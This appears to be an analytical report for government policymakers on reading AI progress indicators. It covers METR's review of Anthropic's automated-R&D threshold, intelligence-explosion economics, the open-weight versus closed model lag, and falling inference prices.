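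METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

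The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR measured from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, doubling its pace might not double the company's earlier best. The threshold of two is also in the middle of METR's range, so the true figure is probably about as likely to be above it as below. Anthropic's trigger would have been easier to use if it had stated the baseline as a number and specified how confident the company must be that progress had doubled.

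The evidence was poor in METR's previous review, which covered Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents and too few answer options to reveal much about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a possible large acceleration before full automation. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of other evidence, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. The November assessment used far better data, but only one company has so far allowed that kind of study.

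### Google DeepMind's different result

Google released its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October with a new model. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing and organisational investment.

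But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress if new ideas are getting harder to find and the laboratory needs AI's help just to maintain its pace. Also, the October figures covered work up to Gemini 4 Argon, while Kavukcuoglu spoke at the end of November, when newer internal models may have been contributing more. People also choose their words differently in a safety report than in a press interview.

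The gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real. AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's development work by August, and a company that needs a person's help with seven out of eight code changes probably gets less from AI. If Anthropic had accelerated and some competitors had not, pooling their models could easily show a speed-up of about 1.4. But each company designed its own index and chose its own baseline, so the same progress could look steady on one and accelerating on the other.

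One company's result is weaker evidence for a government than two would be. A government's strategy could also depend on which of two defensible analyses of the same kind of data it trusts. For illustration, if an official thinks a reading like METR's 1.9 would turn up in 60 per cent of fast futures and 25 per cent of slow ones, the likelihood ratio is 2.4. That would raise an initial estimate of 30 per cent for a fast world to 51 per cent, just past the switching point of 50 per cent that applies when both mistakes are equally bad. If the official instead trusts the pooled figure of 1.4, and thinks it would turn up in 60 per cent of fast futures and 45 per cent of slow ones, the estimate would rise only to 36 per cent.

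### Returns to research effort

A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a one-time increase or the start of further acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines the possibility that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build.

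Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, provided that models as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's models. Allowing for a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

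A large workforce might still run out of good ideas. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side of the equation is how fast software improves. The number λ reflects how much additional research labour helps, and β reflects how much harder new advances become as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, research labour (E) rises in proportion to the level of software (A), so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β.

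If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, as long as r stays above 1. The table assumes full automation, a β of 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, the doubling time Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

| r | Time for software to become 32 times better | Pace at that point | Time until the pace is ten times faster |
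|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 months | Half the starting pace | Never |
| 1.0 | 23 months | Unchanged | Never |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 2 times faster | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 14 months | 4 times faster | 17 months |

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of r, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas, Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They conclude that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress.

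The uncertainty in r is enough to reverse that conclusion. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. They also measure research labour crudely, by counting the people who published papers in a field. The data come from years when computing was growing very fast, and some apparent software gains may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower once computing grew slowly.

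Other errors push the estimate too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run. They also treat a better model as more researchers of the same ability, though one brilliant researcher may find what a thousand mediocre ones would miss. On balance, r seems slightly more likely than not to be above 1, but a government shouldn't treat it as established.

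### What could slow the loop

The calculation also leaves out every research input except labour, and the most important omission is probably computing for experiments. If a useful experiment takes 1 per cent of the computing of a full-size training run, a company with enough spare computing for ten full-size runs can do 1,000 experiments, whether it has a thousand researchers or 20 million. More efficient software would not automatically allow more experiments, because the full-size run and the experiment would both need less computing and the company would probably use the savings to build a larger model.

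According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, but researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a fairly optimistic conclusion about this bottleneck because better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past.

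Long training runs, which can now take three months or more, could be a harder limit. If progress became ten times faster, each three-month run would have to produce about two and a half years' worth of today's progress, or companies would have to avoid relying on long runs. They could keep improving the same model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability sooner. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

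Data is a bigger problem in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system better than they are. Mathematics and coding depend less on internet text and human examples, because a model can learn from its own attempts once they are checked. This is partly true of AI research too, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether the change helped. Biology has fewer quick checks of this kind.

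Hard-to-automate tasks are the last of the main bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which growth could explode despite such tasks, but only if AI automated both software and hardware research quickly enough. There is almost no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate for long.

Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence available, because METR saw forecasts and training data that academic researchers have never had. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, and a computing bottleneck might not become obvious until AI has taken over more of the work.

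### The case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technologist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop is far too weak to produce one. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all of the research.

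In a simplified model, a loop sustains itself when each advance leads to another of the same size without outside help. If the loop is five times too weak, an advance of 10 points leads to another 2 points, then 0.4, and so on, and the total never passes 12.5. AI's contribution would still be useful, but continued progress would depend on more chips and researchers.

Naam supports the estimate by pointing out that real research is harder than benchmarks, and he thinks OpenAI's data on its own staff's work show a weak feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find, so progress has needed exponentially more resources to maintain its pace, and better AI may be necessary just to keep it from slowing. In late September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

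METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, makes the last of these points harder to defend, at least for Anthropic. Naam did not have scores for the company's unreleased models, and the public models alone fit his view better. Chan and colleagues' estimate of r also conflicts with his, since a value of 1.4 would mean the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself once research was fully automated. The two numbers come from different models and should not be compared directly, but they imply incompatible conclusions about whether the same loop can sustain itself.

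His argument about resources is stronger. Cotra accepts part of it, because in her calculation AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace. But she thinks that help could grow fast enough for acceleration to compound, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that a trend measured on well-specified tasks will also hold for the parts of research that are hardest to specify. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

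Forecasters on both sides have reason to be cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Naam points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, takes no position on whether an explosion will happen. He doubts that the answer matters much, because he thinks AI will probably surpass people in most respects either way. That may be true for a finance ministry planning over decades, but whether the change takes two years or fifteen matters to a government deciding how to divide next year's chips and electricity.

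### Readings that would favour each side

The AECI slope over the next year would be informative. The table starts from the old pace of 15.5 points a year and gives the points gained if progress returns to that pace, stays 1.9 times faster, or speeds up steadily from 1.9 to 4 times faster over twelve months. (The paths are illustrative.)

| Time from now | Back to the old pace | Stays at 1.9 | Rises from 1.9 to 4 |
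|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| 6 months | 8 points | 15 points | 19 points |
| 12 months | 16 points | 29 points | 46 points |

If each score has an error of a few points, a government could tell within about six months whether Anthropic had fallen back to its old pace. It would probably need most of a year to distinguish a steady pace from a rising one. A gain of 16 points would support Naam and suggest that Anthropic's speedup was temporary. A gain of 46 points would be strong evidence for compounding, provided that computing had not also grown faster and that the benchmarks still had plenty of unsolved problems.

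A gain of 29 points would be much more ambiguous. It would fit both a single lasting improvement in how Anthropic does research and Cotra's account, in which AI's help keeps growing but diminishing returns offset the increase. Better measures of researchers' productivity could distinguish the two. The loop would look weak if AI doubled staff productivity again and the slope stayed the same, but strong if modest productivity gains came with a steeper slope.

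An upward bend in Google DeepMind's index would also be strong evidence of acceleration, especially if outside evaluators confirmed it on problems the company had never seen. Faster progress on real projects that take weeks and have no simple marking scheme would be strong evidence too. Steady growth in the index, despite a large rise in the share of Google's research that AI leads, would be evidence against acceleration.

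Data on computing could narrow the range of estimates for r. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of computing to work on the same research problem. If teams with a tenth of the computing made nearly as much progress, computing for experiments would be a weak bottleneck and a software-only explosion would be more plausible. If their progress fell almost in proportion, millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and control of the chip supply would matter more than the number or quality of the researchers.

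## What does the lag between open-weight and closed models show?

The best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models of three to ten months earlier, depending on who measures the lag and which tests they use. The lag is evidence of how easily developers can copy an advance, which is one of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. It is much weaker evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because a four-month lag can mean a small gap in capability when progress is slow or a large one when it is fast.

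### How analysts compute the lag

To measure the lag, an analyst takes the score of the best open-weight model and finds when a closed model first reached it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that its score was level with that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and nobody had. An official who compared one analyst's release-day figure with another's average over several months could easily mistake this difference in method for a change in the lag.

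The capability gap is the difference between the best open and closed scores on a single date. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, so the gap was about 8 points.

### Why the estimates differ

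Epoch AI has published two estimates of the lag in general capability and one of the lag in cyber security (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cyber capability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two Chinese models, first DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

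| Source | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability and cyber | 6 and 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
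| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Part of the spread comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI refits the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. Its May estimate counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 per cent of those samples. If Epoch AI had required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag would have been six months instead of four.

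The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence that open models were falling behind. The October figure was really 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch AI switched from averaging the lag across levels of capability in October to averaging it across days in May.

Estimates of the lag in cyber capability depend on the length of the task. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also gave models a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few simulations of this kind. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

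People sometimes confuse the lag between open and closed models with the lag between Chinese and American models, which Epoch AI put at an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The two overlap because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. But some Chinese models are closed, and in mid-2024 the best open model was American.

### Training towards the test

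The measured lag can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. The analysts measured about 110 intervals, each running from the first time a closed model passed a given score on a benchmark to the first time an open model did.

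The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train their models more heavily for public benchmarks, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. But some of the difference may be an artefact of the testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score. OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath problems could also have raised a closed model's score on one of the private tests.

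CAISI found an even bigger difference for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report but eight months behind on the suite CAISI had fixed before seeing any results. The gap nearly vanished on tests that every good model passes. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

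GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The private tests are the better guide for a government that wants to know what an open model could do in a ministry or for an attacker, and they suggest a lag closer to eight months than four.

### Distillation

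Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model's outputs without knowing how it was built. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai, which has been building this line of models since 2021, is very good at its job.

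Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company get close to the broad abilities of a frontier model with several times less computing power, but probably not with ten times less, which is roughly the disadvantage many open developers face. The size of the distilled model is one limit. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 80 per cent on a mathematics competition, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 73 and 29 per cent respectively.

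Distillation distorts the lag in two ways. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers optimised for than on other work, which makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Distillation also makes the lag depend on what closed developers choose to sell. If they offered their best models only to selected customers, followers would lose a source of training data, and the lag could grow even if the followers' research was as good as before.

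Kimi K3 may be an example of the first problem. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later and that it rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tend to support Amodei. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. When asked to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

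### Models nobody outside has seen

Almost every estimate of the lag compares only public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing training to release GPT-4, and estimates that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable 5, its public counterpart.

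Delays of that size could make the real lag more than twice the measured one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1. If, for illustration, Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 114 days after training and Moonshot had held Kimi for 14, the two models would have been finished 164 days apart. The delay can also change for reasons unrelated to copying. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That added two weeks to the measured lag without making the model any worse.

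### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues say the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each of three eras. In their account, an era starts when a closed developer introduces a new kind of model, other companies then work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next new idea. Open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of agents.

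The trend covers only three eras, and its last point depends on a judgement about which closed model to compare against. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

Extending a straight-line trend from one index can mislead even more. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) did this with a popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He warned against believing the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

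On balance, the lag has gone up and down since 2024 without a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the ECI gap at 5 points on 1 September, below Epoch AI's average of 8, but Mozilla expects the gap to reset with every round of releases.

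The lag can shrink because closed models are improving more slowly, even if copying has not become easier. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B closed the gap on the ECI completely by matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It caught up partly because progress in closed models had slowed. Cloutier and colleagues note that the leading closed models had improved little since GPT-4, because OpenAI was making its models cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

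### The same lag at two speeds

To convert a lag into a gap in capability, multiply it by the pace of the closed frontier:

gap in points = points per year × lag in months / 12

The gap in ECI scores between open-weight and closed models can double even if the lag in months stays the same, because the gap also depends on how fast scores rise. The scores of leading closed models rose by about 14 points a year between early 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace, a four-month lag amounts to a gap of 4.7 points, and at twice that pace it would amount to 9.3.

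Epoch AI's own average gap in spring 2026 was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, which seems too large for a lag of four months. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI used the generous 5 per cent rule for catching up when it measured the lag, but ordinary central scores when it measured the gap. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, which at 14 points a year comes to 7 points, within Epoch AI's interval. An official who combined the two published figures without noticing this would conclude that the frontier was rising by 24 points a year and might mistake that for a sharp acceleration.

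The lag is also slow to react when the leaders speed up. Suppose closed models double their pace from 14 to 28 points a year. In one case, open models keep following four months behind. In the other, they carry on at the old pace. (These paths are illustrative.)

| Months since closed models sped up | Open models keep following | Open models stay at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points, 4 months | 4.7 points, 4 months |
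| 4 | 9.3 points, 4 months | 9.3 points, 4 months |
| 8 | 9.3 points, 4 months | 14 points, 6 months |
| 12 | 9.3 points, 4 months | 18.7 points, 8 months |

The two cases are identical for the first four months, because open models are still reaching levels that closed models reached before speeding up. During that time, the lag stays at four months while the gap between their levels doubles. A government that tracked only the lag would need most of a year to learn that open models were falling further behind.

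Real scores show how uneven the exchange between months and points can be. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the frontier, 84 days more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those 84 days corresponded to 14 points on Raschka's index, while the 93 days between Kimi and the leading Claude model corresponded to 31. (Points on that index may not be evenly spaced, so this is only suggestive.)

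Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models reach a given task horizon 4.4 months after closed ones, and equates this lag to closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, as reported in November, the same lag would mean closed models handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

The lag alone therefore does little to distinguish a fast world from a slow one. In a fast world, the leaders would use more of the best AI for their own research, which could leave followers further behind, but followers would also have AI to help them copy the leaders. If a lag of three to six months had a 50 per cent chance of occurring in a fast world and a 55 per cent chance in a slow one (illustrative numbers again), observing it would lower a government's estimated probability of a fast world only from 30 to 28 per cent.

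### What each strategy should take from it

A shrinking lag weakens the case for a frontier-first strategy, because a lead that costs tens of billions of dollars would last only weeks. It would help an adoption-first government, whose hospitals and firms could run models nearly as good as the best on their own machines. The exception is Sullivan and Feldman's World Three, in which progress is fast and copying is easy. Even a few weeks' lead could matter there.

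With a stable lag of four to eight months, a leader has to keep spending to keep its lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the state can do in those months. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. That time is limited even though open models remain behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users.

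A growing lag seems good for frontier-first governments and bad for countries that depend on open models, but how much either group should react depends on why the lag is growing.

| Why the lag grows | How secure the lead is | Frontier-first response | Adoption-first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open developers lack computing power | Secure while the shortage lasts | Put more weight on chip controls and data centres | Buy computing power, or contract for closed models |
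| Leaders keep methods and their best models secret | One theft or leak could end it | Spend on security before more training | Negotiate access to restricted models |
| Developers stop publishing weights | Rivals may be as close as before | Measure rivals' closed models before relaxing | Help to fund open models, or accept dependence on a supplier |

Unlike the other two causes, secrecy involves a trade-off. A laboratory that withholds its best model makes distillation harder, but it also keeps the model from paying customers and allied countries, so a government that protects its lead this way can lose exports.

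Developers switch between open and closed releases often enough that this alone can change the lag. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but the company later moved towards closed ones, then said it would eventually publish versions of its next generation. Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek-R1. By April 2026 Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated banning them but decided against it. If the three or four best Chinese developers stopped publishing, the measured lag would jump within months, and American officials might wrongly conclude that China had fallen behind.

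They could check by comparing each country's closed models with its open ones. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below the open Kimi K2.6. There was little sign then that Chinese companies were selling much better models than they gave away, although they too may have had stronger unreleased ones.

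## What do falling prices for running AI models show?

A given level of AI capability gets much cheaper every year, which helps any government that wants small firms and hospitals to use AI. But falling prices are weak evidence about the speed of AI progress, because they should fall quickly even if progress is slow. "Price" can also mean the lowest price for a fixed level of capability, the price of the best model, or the bill for a finished task, and these have moved in different directions.

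### A fixed level of capability

In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, the pieces of text companies count to measure use. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens. In 2025 Epoch AI fitted trends to such price drops and found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on those questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest all came in the latest year of data, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

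Those figures ignore how many tokens a model needs. Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, so they can be cheap per token and still expensive to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, instead worked out what each model cost to take a whole benchmark. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

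ln(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ × time

The number b₂ measures how cost changes over time among models with the same score. By this method, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

The newest estimate is a little higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that prices have fallen 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That is four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Their main example is OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a fall that Tabarrok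 (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the 13-fold estimate, so the example is not typical.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent). This index covers the whole market, while Roodman tracks only the cheapest way to reach each score and also counts the savings when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu could not test the 13-fold figure because the data on tokens per task covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest prices.

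A budget depends heavily on the choice of estimate. Suppose a health service spends $10 million a year running models and its needs stay the same.

| Basis | Annual fall | Yearly cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | $60,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| Zhu, at constant capability | 40 per cent | $3.6 million |
| Zhu, keeping the same model | 7 per cent | $8.7 million |

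The last row differs so much because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Nearly all of the decline in Zhu's index came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. A health service that takes a year to approve each new model will therefore miss much of the saving.

### Why prices fall

Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition can all lower prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained in earlier work that the cause matters because competition stops lowering prices once profit margins are thin, but technical progress can continue.

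To separate the causes, the paper looks at open-weight models. Anyone can host one, so no host can charge much more than its costs, and a falling price should mostly reflect better technology. The paper then removes the effect of cheaper chips, using an estimate that hardware costs for the same performance fall by 30 per cent a year. The remaining fall is its estimate of the contribution from algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and distillation. The factors in each column below multiply to give the total.

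| Cause of the annual fall | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Algorithms are the largest factor on both tests. The two estimates agree closely, but this is partly luck, since their 90 per cent intervals are wide: 1.5 to 6.8 for the first and 1.4 to 7.9 for the second. The competition figures are rougher still, because they count the whole difference between open-weight models and the full market as the effect of competition.

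### The best model available

Prices at the top of the market have no such clear trend. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 60 price records into three tiers. In the cheapest tier, prices halved every 1.1 years. In the flagship tier, time explained only 3 per cent of the variation, and there were only twelve data points. (Halving every 1.1 years is a fall of 47 per cent a year, which is easy to confuse with Roodman's 47 per cent a quarter.)

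Du's tiers have a serious flaw, because a model counts as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any flagship whose price falls to $5 or less drops out of the tier. Inferse's *Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from late September, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Du's rule would class as mid-range. At the cheap end, Du found small models from the company Liquid at $0.01 per million tokens in March 2026, when the median model on the market cost $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens.

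Tracking prices by product name is no more reliable. In early August, CostPerPrompt's *Live AI API Pricing & LLM Cost Calculators* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 for input and $30 for output. By the end of September, a Sol model's price had fallen by more than half. But OpenAI's strongest models are now called Astra, so some of that drop may only reflect that Sol is now a lower-tier product.

The best models have also become more expensive to use, regardless of how their price per token has changed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

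Gundlach and colleagues found that performance on the GPQA Diamond benchmark improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant. The other half of the improvement was associated with spending more on each answer. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. A government that tracks scores without costs could therefore overestimate how much the technology has improved.

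The philosopher Toby Ord expects such costs to matter for a long time. He thinks companies are running out of gains from reinforcement learning and will have to rely on having models use more computation per answer, which costs money every time someone uses them. In a published reply, Epoch AI accepts the short-run cost but doubts that it will last, because the price of any given capability soon drops. Both could be right about different buyers, since a hospital can wait a year for today's best performance to become cheap, while a cyber defence agency may have to pay the current price.

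### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

The running cost of one attempt at a task is

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose an agent fixes a software bug at GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, and a newer agent does so at GPT-6.1 Sol's. The newer one reads more of the code, tries several repairs and tests each of them. (The token counts and success rates are illustrative.)

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
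|---|---|---|
| Input | 200,000 tokens at $5 per million: $1.00 | 1,500,000 tokens at $2 per million: $3.00 |
| Output | 20,000 tokens at $30 per million: $0.60 | 100,000 tokens at $10 per million: $1.00 |
| Cost of one attempt | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| Chance of success | 25% | 80% |
| Running cost per success | $6.40 | $5.00 |

Tokens are at least 60 per cent cheaper, but an attempt by the newer agent costs two and a half times as much as one by the older agent. The newer agent is still the better buy because the older one needs four attempts on average for each success.

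The difference grows when the cost of human checking is included. If an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, a successful repair costs about $86 with the older agent and $30 with the newer one. Lower token prices account for hardly any of this saving of almost two-thirds. For adoption, the cost of a finished and checked task is the most useful of the three prices.

The price per completed task is also the hardest to find. Zhu tried to build an index of it, but the available token counts all came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the estimates could not show whether the price had risen or fallen.

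### A fall in both worlds

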